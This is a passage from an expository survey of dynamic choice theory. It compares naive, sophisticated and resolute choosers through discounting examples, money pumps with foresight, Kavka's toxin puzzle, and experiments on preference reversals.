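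She ends up worse off by her own biased ranking as well as by an unbiased one. On the first Saturday, the great film in two weeks' time is worth 4 to her and the mediocre film today is worth 3. On later Saturdays she would rather still have the voucher. She would give up as much as 3.5 units on the first Saturday to commit herself to seeing the best film. The naive chooser does better because she wrongly expects to hold out for a later film, so she waits, which happens to be the right choice.

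O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a sophisticated chooser never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences, whether the costs or the rewards are immediate. This is because a naive chooser acts only if today looks better than every later date, while a sophisticated chooser acts if today looks better than the one date on which she would otherwise act. Acting sooner usually helps when the task is unpleasant, but often hurts when it is pleasant.

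It can also make her act sooner than someone with no bias. In another of their examples, a student has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and would miss televised sport worth 3, 8 or 13 respectively. The paper is worth 12 if she writes it on Friday evening and 18 if she has a whole day for it. An unbiased student would write on Saturday, for a net gain of 10. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, she sees on Friday that she would put it off on Saturday, because writing then would seem worth 9 − 8 = 1, while writing on Sunday would seem worth ½ × (18 − 13) = 2.5. So on Friday she is choosing between writing now, which seems worth 6 − 3 = 3, and writing on Sunday, which seems worth 2.5. She writes on Friday, for a true gain of 9. A naive student writes on Sunday and gains 5.

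O'Donoghue and Rabin also show that a very slight bias can seriously harm only naive people when costs are immediate, and only sophisticated people when rewards are immediate. Suppose someone with a $\beta$ of 0.9 has a bottle of wine that would give her 1 unit of pleasure this week and 10% more for each week she keeps it, up to week 52. If she is sophisticated, she knows that if she waited, she would drink it next week. That is worth 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 to her now, so she drinks it today for 1 unit. If she is naive, she plans to wait until week 52 but drinks it in week 51, and gets about 117 units.

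### Nearly correct forecasts

Most people are probably somewhere between the naive and the sophisticated chooser. *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Sarver, 2024) analyzes this middle case, in which a person knows that she will be biased but underestimates how much. The woman with the report would then make each choice with a $\beta$ of 0.5 but predict her later choices with a higher $\beta$.

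If she predicts with a figure of at least 5/8, she writes on the fourth Saturday, like the naive chooser. Below 8/13, she writes on the second, like the sophisticated one. Between 8/13 and 5/8, she writes on the first, as an unbiased person would. At 0.62, for example, she expects to skip the second Saturday and write on the third, when the cost is 8. Half of 8 is more than the current cost of 3, so she writes the report now, whereas a better forecast would have led her to wait until the second Saturday.

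For any given task, an accurate enough forecast leads to the same behaviour as perfect foresight, but Sarver shows that no margin of error is small enough for every task. Suppose a gardener's $\beta$ is 0.5, she believes that it will be 0.55, and the weeding grows by 90% a day from 10 minutes. Doing it tomorrow always seems to take 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95 times as much effort as doing it today, so she waits. She expects to do it tomorrow, because with a $\beta$ of 0.55 waiting another day would seem to take 1.045 times as much effort. On day 10 the job takes her about 102 hours. With perfect foresight she would have done it on day 0.

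Perfect foresight can also produce odd behavior in tasks like this. A sophisticated gardener whose weeds grow by half each day does the job immediately, on day 0, if the deadline is day 10, but waits until day 1 if the deadline is day 9. Reasoning back from the deadline, she sees that she would do the job on every second day if it were still undone, so her choice today depends on whether the number of days left is even or odd. Sarver finds this pattern strange and perhaps unrealistic, and attributes it partly to the fixed deadline and the lack of uncertainty. Later models with uncertainty and no last period give a more natural result, in which people act once the effort required falls below a certain level.

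A naive chooser might also learn from experience. Hu and Zhou imagine one who faces the same problem repeatedly and each time expects to behave later as she did in the previous round. Her last choice is right from the beginning, and each round corrects at least one more choice, counting back from the end. The woman with the report would need two rounds. After missing the best film once, she expects to delay until the fourth Saturday again, so she writes the report on the first. In the next round she realises that she would have written it on the second Saturday if she had waited, so she waits until then.

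The second lesson is harder to learn than the first, because she has not reached the second Saturday since she changed her expectations and has to work out what she would have done there. If she relies only on what she has seen herself do, she may keep writing the report on the first Saturday, which is the better date.

### Exploiting someone who looks ahead

The academic with circular preferences would pay \$20 to exchange the full professorship for the assistant post, the assistant post for the associate post, and the associate post for the full professorship. If the dean stops making offers after a refusal, foresight keeps the academic from paying for all three trades and ending up where he started. He makes the first trade but refuses the second, because he knows it would lead to the third and he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship.

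McClennen argued in 1990 that foresight protects people from money pumps in general, and Wlodek Rabinowicz agreed in 1995. Two years later Rabinowicz found a pump that works on people who look ahead, which he sets out in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). The dean only has to visit three times and, if the academic refuses an offer, make the same one on his next visit.

The academic's final post and total payment now depend only on how many trades he makes. If he makes none, he keeps the full professorship. After one trade he has the assistant post and has paid \$20, after two he has the associate post and has paid \$40, and after three he has the full professorship again and has paid \$60. He prefers each result to the one before it, so on the last visit he will accept whatever the dean offers. On the second visit he can foresee this, so he knows that accepting means one more trade in total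 than refusing, and he accepts. On the first visit he foresees that accepting leads to three trades and refusing leads to two, so he accepts and ends up paying \$60 for the post he already had.

This result faces the usual objection to full backward induction. The method counts refusing the first offer as irrational, and one irrational choice can lead to others. So if he refused it, he might doubt, perhaps correctly, that he would accept the later offers. Without the prediction that he would accept them, he has no clear reason to accept the first.

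In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid the problem by changing the order of the offers. The academic starts with the full professorship, and the dean announces three offers in advance. Accepting any of them ends the negotiation.

1. He can pay \$20 to keep the full professorship.
2. If he refuses, he can exchange it for the associate post.
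3. If he refuses again, he can exchange it for the assistant post.

At the third offer, he would take the assistant post, which he prefers to the full professorship. At the second, he would take the associate post, because he prefers it to the assistant post he would otherwise get. At the first, he is therefore choosing between the full professorship less \$20 and the associate post, so he pays the \$20. If he had refused all three offers, he would have kept the full professorship without paying.

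As in the game with the two urns, a proof by contradiction makes full backward induction unnecessary. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. He would then reach the second offer without having done anything irrational, and would still trust himself to choose rationally. If it were rational to refuse that offer too, he could expect to take the assistant post at the third. But he prefers the associate post, which he would get by accepting the second offer, so refusing it can't be rational. He would therefore accept it and end up with the associate post. Since he prefers the full professorship less \$20, which he would get by accepting the first offer, refusing that offer can't be rational either.

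Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the series so that the first payment is just over a million dollars. Each possible offer costs one cent more than the next, and his preferences between neighbouring posts in the circle always outweigh one cent. He pays at once to avoid the second offer, which he would have accepted to avoid the third, and so on. The three-offer version requires very little foresight, but this one needs more than 100 million possible offers. Real people couldn't think that far ahead, so it is a better illustration of the logic than of any danger to them.

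Other philosophers have tried to do without backward induction. In Tom Dougherty's version, the agent starts with one unit of each of three goods and is offered trades that it prefers to accept whatever it does about the other trades. This works only if the goods come in interchangeable units and accepting one trade doesn't affect how the agent handles the next. In John Cantwell's version, the agent always pays for something it could have had free, but that may not be what it started with. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that such an agent may be better off than before, so it isn't clear that anyone has exploited it.

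By paying \$20 in the three-offer pump, the academic removes later options that he would take if he still had them, just as Ulysses does by accepting the rope. Similarly, the drug user gives up 4 units to have b removed, for an outcome that she could have had for nothing by stopping in time. So people with circular preferences aren't the only ones who give something up for what they could have kept free. Sophisticated people whose rankings change do it whenever they give something up to precommit, and few of us would call Ulysses irrational for accepting the rope.

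Rabinowicz thinks that one person at different times can be like a married couple who share their money, either of whom can make a deal. Suppose the wife prefers an estate car to a saloon and a saloon to a van, while the husband prefers a van to an estate car. For a fee each time, a dealer can exchange their saloon for an estate car with her, the estate car for a van with him, and the van for the saloon with her. The couple end up with their original saloon and less money, although neither of them has circular preferences or has chosen irrationally. Rabinowicz concludes that being open to exploitation doesn't by itself prove anyone irrational.

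The comparison with the husband and wife suits the drug user better than the academic, because her earlier and later selves disagree, as the couple do. The academic has the same preferences at every offer, and he knows it, so he can't blame his loss on a change of mind. Rabinowicz acknowledges this difference, and his conclusion leaves open the possibility that circular preferences may be irrational for some other reason.

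### What looking ahead guarantees

If an option at node 1 ends the tree, a sophisticated chooser compares it with what she will otherwise get. As long as her forecast is right, she can't end up with anything she ranks below that option at node 1. This is why the drug user gets at least c. It also rules out the loss from an improved copy, such as the commuter's £12 taxi, since the copy is always available at node 1.

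An outcome that takes several of her own choices to reach has no similar protection. She has to wait on three Saturdays to see the best film, and the academic has to refuse three offers to keep the full professorship without paying. If a sophisticated chooser foresees that a later self won't make one of the necessary choices, she rules the outcome out, even when all her selves would prefer it to what she gets instead.

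The protection also favours whichever ranking a person has first. If the woman who finds jazz tedious foresees that the season of concerts would lead her to love it, she turns the concerts down and stays at home. She avoids the worst outcome by her present ranking, but she also never becomes someone who would have been grateful that she went.

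## Keeping to a plan against later preferences

A sophisticated drug user refuses the drug because she knows she wouldn't stop. She gives up the outcome she likes best because of a choice she herself would make later. McClennen thought she could do better by making that later choice differently.

A person's plans and later choices can agree in two ways, as McClennen explains. A sophisticated chooser adopts only plans that fit what she expects to do. A resolute chooser makes her later choices fit her plan:

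1. At the start, she ranks whole plans by the outcomes they lead to.
2. She adopts the best one.
3. At each later node, she does what she planned, unless she has learned something new about the outcomes.

The potential addict initially ranks stopping in time (a) above refusing the drug (c), and refusing above addiction (b). If she is resolute, she takes the drug and stops at node 2 as planned, although by then she would rather continue. She gets 10 by her initial ranking, compared with the sophisticated chooser's 6, without needing any form of precommitment. Similarly, a resolute academic refuses all three of the dean's offers and keeps his full professorship without paying \$20.

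DesRoches gives an everyday example in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*. Joe cares about his health and is about to enter a cafeteria, where he knows the cake will tempt him. If he is sophisticated, he first drinks a litre of water, which is uncomfortable but reduces his craving, and then takes fruit. If he is resolute, he decides on fruit and takes it without needing the water. McClennen adds that precommitment reduces people's freedom and flexibility. For example, Ulysses' crew could mutiny while he is tied up.

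Resolute choice has a drawback too. In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek takes three conditions from McClennen. An agent should carry out its plans, reach the same outcome whether it chooses all at once or in steps, and respect separability. An agent with unstable preferences can't always meet all three. The naive drug user doesn't carry out her plan. The sophisticated one would choose outcome a from a menu of all three but gets c in the tree. The resolute one violates separability, because she stops at node 2 but would carry on if she faced the same two options without having made a plan.

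### Whether both selves gain

Someone who always carries out her earlier plans may be unfairly forcing her earlier preferences on her later self. McClennen therefore defends resolute choice only when it leaves each self better off than sophisticated choice would. He compares the selves to two people who could gain by cooperating.

In one of his games, Ann can end the game immediately with 3 units for each player, or let Bea move. Bea can then trust Ann or protect herself. If Bea trusts her, Ann chooses between 4 units each and 5 for herself with 1 for Bea. If Bea protects herself, Ann's best reply gives them 2 each. Reasoning backward, Bea expects Ann to take the 5, so she would protect herself. Ann foresees this and ends the game with 3 each, although both would prefer 4 each.

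Whether the drug user's two selves can gain in the same way depends on how she ranks c at node 2. If her later ranking is b, a, c, both selves prefer a to c, so both do better if she is resolute. If it is c, b, a, she wishes she had never started. Resolute choice then gives her later self the outcome she likes least, whereas sophisticated choice would have given her the one she likes best. The later self also loses if her ranking is b, c, a. Resolute choice therefore meets McClennen's condition only if she comes to prefer a brief experience of the drug to none at all.

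Keeping to a plan can seem perverse even when both selves gain from it. The woman who finds jazz tedious will later rank a lifetime of concerts first, one season second and staying at home last. If she is resolute, she goes for one season and then gives up the music she has come to love. Both selves prefer this to staying at home, but it is hard to see why she should stop.

Verbeek discusses a similar case from the philosopher David Gauthier. Mark is a boy who thinks girls are disgusting but expects to change his mind in a year or so. He could go to an all-male boarding school, or resolve to avoid girls no matter how he feels later. Verbeek thinks he should do neither, because his values will change as he grows up and he has no good reason to guard against that.

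The drug user may also be a poor example because McClennen's argument applies to people who could still follow their plan but would rather not. He sets aside cases where something overwhelms a person's will, such as those involving physically addictive drugs. Verbeek likewise thinks the potential addict should be sophisticated, because stopping would take more willpower than she has. From here on, we assume she could stop at node 2 if she chose to.

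### Why the later self would comply

Strotz would object that nothing makes her stop at node 2, where she prefers to carry on. If she won't follow the plan that leads to a, she shouldn't count it among her options at node 1.

McClennen replies that only her own habit of choosing afresh at every node prevents her from getting a. Once she sees this, she has a reason to change the habit. Decision theorists already reason this way when they advise naive choosers to become sophisticated. They point out what naive choosers lose and assume that people who understand these losses can change how they choose.

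But becoming resolute is a bigger change than becoming sophisticated. Becoming sophisticated only improves a naive chooser's predictions, and she still does what she most wants at every node, whereas a resolute chooser has to do something she doesn't want to do. By node 2, the drug user can also no longer end up with c, the outcome she became resolute to avoid.

According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen thinks the later self has an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolution when this is best for the selves together. It isn't clear what incentive the drug user has, since she would like the outcome of breaking the resolution even more. Perhaps breaking it would make it harder for her to trust herself next time. But then carrying on has a drawback that the tree left out. If that drawback is large enough, she no longer prefers to carry on, and even a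 sophisticated chooser would take the drug and stop.

Jaffray suggests that a person's earlier and later selves should find it easier to cooperate than separate players do, because they share a mind and can't bluff or hide their intentions from each other. This helps only if the later self intends to cooperate, since the earlier self can also see when she doesn't.

Another possible answer is that adopting a plan makes a person unable to abandon it. Gustafsson rejects this in *Money-Pump Arguments*, because people who keep to their plans are still able to break them. If a resolution did make breaking the plan impossible, making one would be another option at node 1 and should be included in the decision tree. It could also have a price, like other forms of precommitment, and she wouldn't choose it if the price were high enough.

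### Reasons from options already lost

Even if the drug user can keep to the plan, she still needs a reason to do so at node 2. The plan was worth adopting because it leads to something better than c. But c is no longer available at node 2, so by separability it should no longer affect her choice.

McClennen asks why anyone should accept separability. Even if only a person's present preferences can move her to act, she may now have a reason to carry out what she decided earlier. So separability doesn't follow from the argument that a past decision can't act on her from a distance. Many theorists find it obvious that separability is part of being consistent, but many don't, so McClennen thinks intuition can't settle the matter. He argues instead that if rational people have to accept separability, they will sometimes end up with less money, freedom and flexibility than people who reject it,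 which he finds paradoxical.

These disadvantages give the drug user a reason at node 1 to want to be resolute. Gauthier argues that she has one at node 2 as well, because she should compare following the plan, which gives her a, with what she would have had if she had never adopted it, which is c, and she prefers a to c. The philosopher Michael Bratman objected, and Gustafsson agrees, that her alternative to a at node 2 is b, which she prefers, so following the plan no longer serves her ends.

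In Bratman's own defence of plans, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, taking a plan seriously includes considering how one will see things at its end. Other things being equal, a person shouldn't abandon a plan if she will regret having done so. This no-regret condition fits the cases of the woman who keeps failing to save for retirement and Quinn's man with the electrical device, since both will be sorry in the end.

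The condition therefore favours stopping if the drug user will wish, after node 2, that she had stopped. It doesn't favour stopping if she will remain a contented addict, even when both selves would have gained from the resolute plan. It also leaves the woman who comes to love jazz free to keep going to concerts. That seems right for her, but many people would still say that the contented addict should have stopped. Bratman allows that regret can be misguided, so he doesn't treat avoiding it as an absolute rule. A critic of the contented addict needs to argue that a lack of regret can be misguided too.

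### Choosing against a strict preference

Gustafsson objects to resolute choice more directly. The outcomes already include everything the drug user cares about, so if she still prefers b to a at node 2, he thinks it is irrational for her to choose a.

Gauthier and McClennen apply the standard of rationality to ways of deliberating instead of to single actions. On their view, a rational person deliberates in the way that best serves her concerns, even if this sometimes leads her to an action that doesn't serve them best. Always choosing the action that best serves her concerns isn't the best way to deliberate, because it prevents her from carrying out useful plans.

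The conflict disappears if the drug user cares about keeping to her plans. Her options at node 2 are then to stop as planned or to carry on and break her plan, and she may prefer to stop. Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about this for its own sake, because merely having made a decision gives her no reason to act on it. He acknowledges that this restricts what people may want, which purely formal decision theory does not. The restriction is also open to doubt, since many people value keeping promises to themselves, and this doesn't seem less reasonable than the party guest's reluctance to take the last apple. McClennen, however, wants to show that people have a reason to be resolute even if they have no such preference.

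She could also avoid the conflict if adopting the plan changed her later preference, so that she wanted to stop at node 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bratman has moved away from the idea that rational people act against their current preferences. He now suggests that when a person should keep to a plan she would rather abandon, there may be rational pressure on her to change that preference.

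If the drug user does change her preference, she no longer has to choose against what she wants. Gustafsson replies that if people have to give up their preferences to avoid a loss, those preferences still seem irrational. This is a good defence of money-pump arguments, because an academic who escapes the dean by giving up his circular preferences has done what the argument implies he should do. The reply is less damaging to the drug user's defenders, who never needed to claim that her later preference was rational. But she may feel the pressure to change it and still want to carry on. In that case, Bratman's later suggestion explains what is wrong with her preference, but not whether she should act on it.

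### The toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle in 1983 that divides the defenders of resolute choice. A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her \$1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it. By the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that. Kavka rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for not drinking.

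Most people would accept a day of illness for a million dollars. But the chooser knows that by tomorrow afternoon she will have nothing to gain from drinking the toxin, so she will find it hard to form a genuine intention to drink it. If she is sophisticated, she won't plan to drink it and won't get the money. Verbeek adds that the billionaire would believe such a plan only if the chooser were resolute, not if she were naive.

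Unlike the drug user's preferences, the woman's don't change. On both days she would most like to have the money without drinking the toxin, and she would rather drink it and have the money than not drink it and have no money. The difficulty arises because she is paid for intending to drink the toxin, whether or not she then drinks it.

Gauthier and McClennen hold that if she did well to adopt the plan, she is rationally required to drink. Their other tests also support drinking, because both of her selves prefer a million dollars and a day of illness to no money and no illness, and she is better off following the plan than if she had never adopted it.

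The no-regret condition doesn't support drinking the toxin. If the woman gets the money and pours the toxin away, she will be rich and healthy the next day, with nothing to regret. So someone can accept Bratman's reason for saving for retirement without concluding that she should drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes wide agreement that the man with the device should stop moving up, but no such agreement that drinking the toxin is rational. Some philosophers find it so implausible that drinking is rational that they count this against Gauthier and McClennen.

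Verbeek points out that a resolute chooser profits here partly because of the kind of chooser she is, not only because of the plans she picks. The philosopher David Velleman denies that such benefits can show that a way of choosing is rational. Verbeek illustrates the problem with an example about belief. In Stalin's Russia, a person might have been safer believing everything the Communist Party claimed, but that wouldn't have made her beliefs rational. Parfit's story of the robber suggests the same distinction. The man had good reason to take a drug that made him irrational, but it doesn't follow that he was rational when he begged the robber to shoot his children.

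A defender of Gauthier and McClennen can reply that we judge beliefs by whether they are true but ways of choosing by whether they succeed. Verbeek admits that Velleman's argument won't persuade someone who starts from that view. He rejects it because he thinks a good way of choosing can fail, just as a careful way of forming beliefs can lead to a false one.

### Between foresight and resolve

Several philosophers and decision theorists have looked for a position between sophisticated and resolute choice. Rabinowicz argues in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995) that an agent can combine foresight with preferences that adjust to its plans, which he calls "wise choice". When choosing a plan, a person can consider whether adopting it would change what she later wants. The drug user can take the drug if deciding to stop at node 2 would make her want to stop when she gets there, but otherwise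 she should refuse it.

A wise chooser gives up separability, because her ranking at node 2 can depend on the plan she has adopted. But she doesn't have to act against her preferences, so she avoids Gustafsson's main objection to resolute choice. This approach helps only people whose preferences respond to their plans, and they also need to predict how strongly their preferences will respond.

Jaffray proposes a procedure for finding a plan that a person's later selves will accept. An adviser first lists some undominated plans. Working back from the last choices, each later self rejects any plan that falls short of the best she could still get from the list by more than a fixed amount. The person's first self then picks her favourite of the remaining plans. If her later selves will accept any loss, she gets the plan her first self prefers, but if they will accept only small losses, they may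 reject every plan.

For Rhoda, who turned down free information and a small bonus, the outcome depends on this limit. Her two undominated plans are to listen and then take either L1, the safe gamble, or L2, the risky one. If she hears that the 89% event hasn't happened, she values L1 at 100 and L2 at about 165, so her later self accepts the plan with L1 only if she is willing to give up about 65. If she is, Rhoda gets L1 and the bonus, which are worth 100.5 to her at the start. If she isn't, only the plan with L2 is left, which is worth 99.51 to her at the start. By her first ranking, she would then have done better to refuse to listen and take L1, worth 100. The procedure keeps her from following a dominated plan, but it can leave her first self worse off than foresight alone would.

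Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, also considers a weaker commitment, in which each self promises to take only steps that belong to at least one undominated plan. This prevents money pumps and keeps people from paying to avoid information. But a person can still combine steps from several undominated plans into a dominated one. To rule this out, her selves have to cooperate more closely. She could compare all the complete plans at the start, but Jaffray warns that this may take too much computation even for problems of moderate size.

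Tenenbaum and Raffman question whether people need a plan. On their view, the man with the device has to stop at some tolerable setting, but it doesn't matter whether he chose it in advance. Likewise, someone who takes a break from writing an important memo to surf the web has done nothing wrong if he stops in time, even without a plan.

This works for tasks made up of many small steps, where no single step decides the outcome. It doesn't help the drug user, who has only one chance to stop. Even someone surfing the web may want a plan if he knows he usually stops too late.

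Verbeek doubts that any one way of choosing suits everyone with unstable preferences. He thinks an agent that minimises regret should be resolute, because he measures its regret against the options it has lost as well as those it still has. He advises the potential addict to be sophisticated and Mark to be naive. All three can have the same pattern of preferences, so his advice depends on why their preferences change.

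### Plans as tie-breakers

Keeping to a plan is easier to defend when a person's preferences are incomplete. Kay can't rank her painting course against a beach holiday, even if the holiday is a day longer. If she plans to take the course, she can follow her plan without giving up anything she prefers.

Gustafsson's money pump for incomplete preferences shows why this matters. Suppose Kay has a place on the course, and a travel agent tells her in advance about a series of offers. If she accepts any of the first three, the series ends.

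1. She can pay \$10 to keep the course.
2. If she refuses, she can pay \$20 to keep it.
3. If she refuses again, she can exchange it for a seven-day holiday.
4. If she refuses a third time, she can keep the course for nothing or exchange it for a six-day holiday.

Suppose too that neither payment is large enough to help her rank the course against the holidays. Gustafsson assumes that a rational person is cautious, meaning that she won't refuse an offer if refusing might leave her with something worse and can't lead to anything she prefers.

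At the last step, Kay might choose either the course or the six-day holiday. If she refuses the third offer, she might therefore get six days of holiday instead of seven, and she can't get anything she prefers to the seven-day holiday, so she would accept. At the second offer, she would therefore be choosing between the course less \$20 and the seven-day holiday. She can't rank these, so she might pay the \$20. To avoid that risk, she accepts the first offer and pays \$10 for a course she could have kept for nothing.

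If she plans to refuse every payment and exchange, she keeps the course without paying. At the first two offers, she prefers this plan to paying. At the third and fourth, she doesn't prefer the holiday to the course, so she has no preference against following her plan. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen have defended incomplete preferences with a similar argument. Bratman holds that people should generally stick to a plan when nothing is wrong with it, which gives the same result. His view would also keep Abraham from setting out to sacrifice Isaac and then turning back, though it wouldn't help him decide whether to set out.

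Gustafsson replies that Kay has no reason to follow her plan at the last step. When she adopted it, she didn't prefer the course to the six-day holiday. Her only reason not to plan on six days was that she could have had seven, and the seven-day holiday is no longer available. Taking the six-day holiday therefore wouldn't be irrational, and she still has to guard against it.

Gustafsson thinks refusing the seven-day holiday is irrational even if she is certain that she will keep to her plan. Suppose she refused it and then took the six-day one. Those two choices together would be irrational. The second would not be irrational by itself, so he concludes that the refusal was. Whether the refusal was rational can't depend on what she does afterwards, he argues, so it is irrational even if she does keep to her plan.

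Oddly, under Gustafsson's argument, Kay still pays \$10 even if she is certain, and correct, that she will keep the course without paying anything if she refuses every offer. Her defenders can say that if she unexpectedly took the six-day holiday, she would have made a reasonable but mistaken prediction, and none of her choices would have been irrational. Rabinowicz suggested a similar example, in which an agent is wrongly confident about its later choice. Gustafsson answers that if no single choice were irrational, the irrationality of the whole series could never guide the agent away from completing it.

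But Kay doesn't need that kind of guidance if she reliably keeps to her plans when she has no preference for breaking them. She could do this out of habit, even if taking the holiday would be equally rational. The drug user needs much more than such a habit, because keeping to her plan means giving up something she wants more.

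## What people do when their preferences reverse

Defenders of foresight and defenders of resolve both assume that people can follow their advice. Economists and psychologists have tested this assumption mostly with gambles, because an experimenter can settle a chance event in seconds but may have to wait months for someone's tastes to change.

### Three ways of offering the same choice

In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito (2007) start from a choice between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50. Suppose a player prefers the certain £30, but also prefers a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30. The second pair of gambles only adds a 75% risk of getting nothing before the first choice, so her preferences violate Independence, as the usual Allais preferences do.

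An experimenter can offer her the first pair in three ways:

- In an isolated choice, she simply picks one of the two.
- In a planned choice, she first has to survive a spin that ends the game three times out of four. Before the spin, she fixes which of the two she will have if the game goes on.
- In a final choice, she faces the same spin but picks only after surviving it.

She prefers the £30 in the isolated choice and the gamble in the planned one. The final choice shows how she deals with the conflict. She takes the gamble, as she would have planned, if she is resolute, and the £30 if she is naive or sophisticated. Someone who maximises expected utility makes the same choice all three times.

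To tell a naive player from a sophisticated one, the experimenter lets the player leave before the spin with a gamble that has a 25% chance of paying £31 and otherwise pays £1. This gamble pays £1 more in either case than a 25% chance of £30, but suppose she ranks it below a 20% chance of £50. A naive player stays in, planning to try for the £50, but takes the £30 if she survives the spin. Either way, she ends up with £1 less than the gamble would have paid. A sophisticated player foresees that she would take the £30, so she leaves. A resolute player stays in and tries for the £50 if she survives.

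### Plans that people drop

In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) gave each participant a single choice in one of the three forms and compared the groups. According to *Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees* (Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues, 2000), planned choices differed significantly from final ones, but final choices didn't differ significantly from isolated ones. The difference between planned and isolated choices was only marginally significant. As a group, people who had survived the chance event seemed to choose as if it had never happened, as separability requires. A group of resolute choosers would not have done this. Because each person chose only once, the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds.

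Busemeyer and colleagues therefore had the same people make all three kinds of choice. At each of four stages, a player could stop and take 4 cents, or pay 1 cent for an 84% chance of moving on. Players who got through all four stages chose between 50 cents for certain and an even chance of winning $1.20 or having to do between 10 and 50 arithmetic problems. The players were 80 students at Purdue University and 79 at Indiana University. Another 49 Indiana students chose between a sure $7 to $11 and a gamble that might pay more or less than that amount. The table gives the share of choices in which players took the gamble.

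| Students | Planned | Final | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue | 62% | 67% | 66% |
| Indiana, with sums as punishment | 56% | 48% | 43% |
| Indiana, money only | 61% | 50% | 44% |

In every group, planned choices differed significantly from the other two kinds combined, and those two didn't differ significantly from each other. The decoy experiments suggested the opposite, since people in them were influenced by an option they had lost.

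Many of the changes were noise. When players faced the same choice twice, several rounds apart, they gave different answers about 30% of the time. Their planned and final choices differed about 8 percentage points more often than that, and their final and isolated choices only 1 point more often. So a player who dropped a plan in this experiment was more likely to be answering inconsistently than to have really changed her preferences.

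Players also kept to their plans more often when they could remember them. When they made the plan and the final choice in the same round, they gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions about 20% of the time, and departed from their plans only 5 percentage points more often than that.

In 65% of the switches at Indiana, people had planned to gamble but then took the sure amount. Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that a possible loss usually grows in importance faster than a possible gain as both come closer. Waiting for the money can't explain all of these switches, because the last group received every payment at the end of the session. At Purdue, the switches went about equally in both directions.

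### Sorting people into types

Hey and Lotito collected bids as well as choices to find out which type each person was. Fifty students at the University of York each played twelve decision trees and bid for the right to play them for money. A bid shows what a player expects to do later. If a spin determines whether she gets to choose between the £30 and the gamble, a naive player bids as if she will take the gamble, even though she will take the £30. A sophisticated player bids what the £30 is worth to her before the spin.

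The trees are informative only if students reach the later choices, so Hey and Lotito fixed the chance events in the real round, which they admit was a deception. They classified each student as the type that best explained that student's 24 answers. This gave 25 naive, 20 resolute and 5 sophisticated students. Of the 28 students whose preferences clearly departed from expected utility theory, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated.

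To check these labels, the researchers fitted four versions of their model, with different assumptions about utility and attitudes to risk. They concluded that using another version might have changed the labels of only two students. But even a student's most likely label may be uncertain. Starting from equal odds for the three types, they gave one student a 63% chance of being naive, a 31% chance of being sophisticated and a 6% chance of being resolute.

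Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a simpler task with 71 participants in Rome. Each participant divided €40 between left and right, and a chance event determined which part she kept. She then divided that part the same way, and a second chance event determined what she was paid.

Suppose left has a 60% chance each time. For one set of preferences that violate Independence, Hey and Panaccione calculate that a naive player first puts €25.55 on left and, if left comes up, divides that money equally between left and right. A resolute player also starts with €25.55 on left but then puts €18.33 of it on left again. A sophisticated player starts with only €20 on left because she knows she will divide it equally later.

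They also looked for a fourth type, who treats each decision as if it were the last. In this problem such a player would make the same choices as the sophisticated one, so they gave participants 27 problems with different chances in order to tell the two types apart.

The resolute model fitted best for 55% of participants, the sophisticated one for 23%, the naive one for 13% and the fourth for 10%. But for 49% of participants, no model fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5% level. Hey and Panaccione could classify 36 people by that standard, and 61% of them were resolute. When they simulated fairly careful players, their method correctly identified all the naive and resolute ones and 97% of the sophisticated ones.

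Both experiments found that many people are resolute, but naive choosers made up half the sample in one and about an eighth in the other. The participants, tasks and statistical methods all differed, so it isn't clear which explains the gap.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Caferra, Hey and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, repeated the Rome experiment without telling players the chances. Players watched a box of moving squares in two colours and judged from it how likely each side was. Of 116 students in Bari, half could win money and half made the same choices with no money to win. This time the researchers put expected utility maximisers in a separate category. The table groups naive players with those who treat each decision as the last.

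| Experiment | People | Naive or short-sighted | Sophisticated | Resolute | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito | 50 | 50% | 10% | 40% | not separated |
| Hey and Panaccione | 71 | 23% | 23% | 55% | not separated |
| Caferra and colleagues, paid | 58 | 5% | 2% | 36% | 57% |
| Caferra and colleagues, unpaid | 58 | 9% | 0% | 24% | 67% |

The figures from Bari depend heavily on the statistical method. Caferra and colleagues simulated players of each type and tried to identify them from their choices. They misidentified half of the simulated expected utility maximisers. They labelled 38% of all the simulated maximisers resolute, slightly more than the share of real paid students who got this label. When they classified the real students, they penalised the resolute model for its extra parameters, which should make the mistake rarer. The resolute model also fitted many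 of those students far better than the alternatives did, so they probably weren't all mislabelled.

The analysis may also have missed some resolute students, because the resolute model may not have been fitted properly to everyone. At least 14 of the 58 paid students have the same published estimates for all four of the model's parameters, as if the fitting procedure had never moved from its starting values.

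Georgalos (2020), in *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, got a very different result from 58 people. They watched a transparent machine blow red, blue and yellow balls around, 20 in all, too quickly to count. In each of 60 questions, they divided tokens among the three colours, knowing that only tokens on the colour drawn would pay. They then learned one colour that had not been drawn, and could move their remaining tokens between the other two. About half behaved like expected utility maximisers. Most of the others were sophisticated, a few were naive and very few were resolute.

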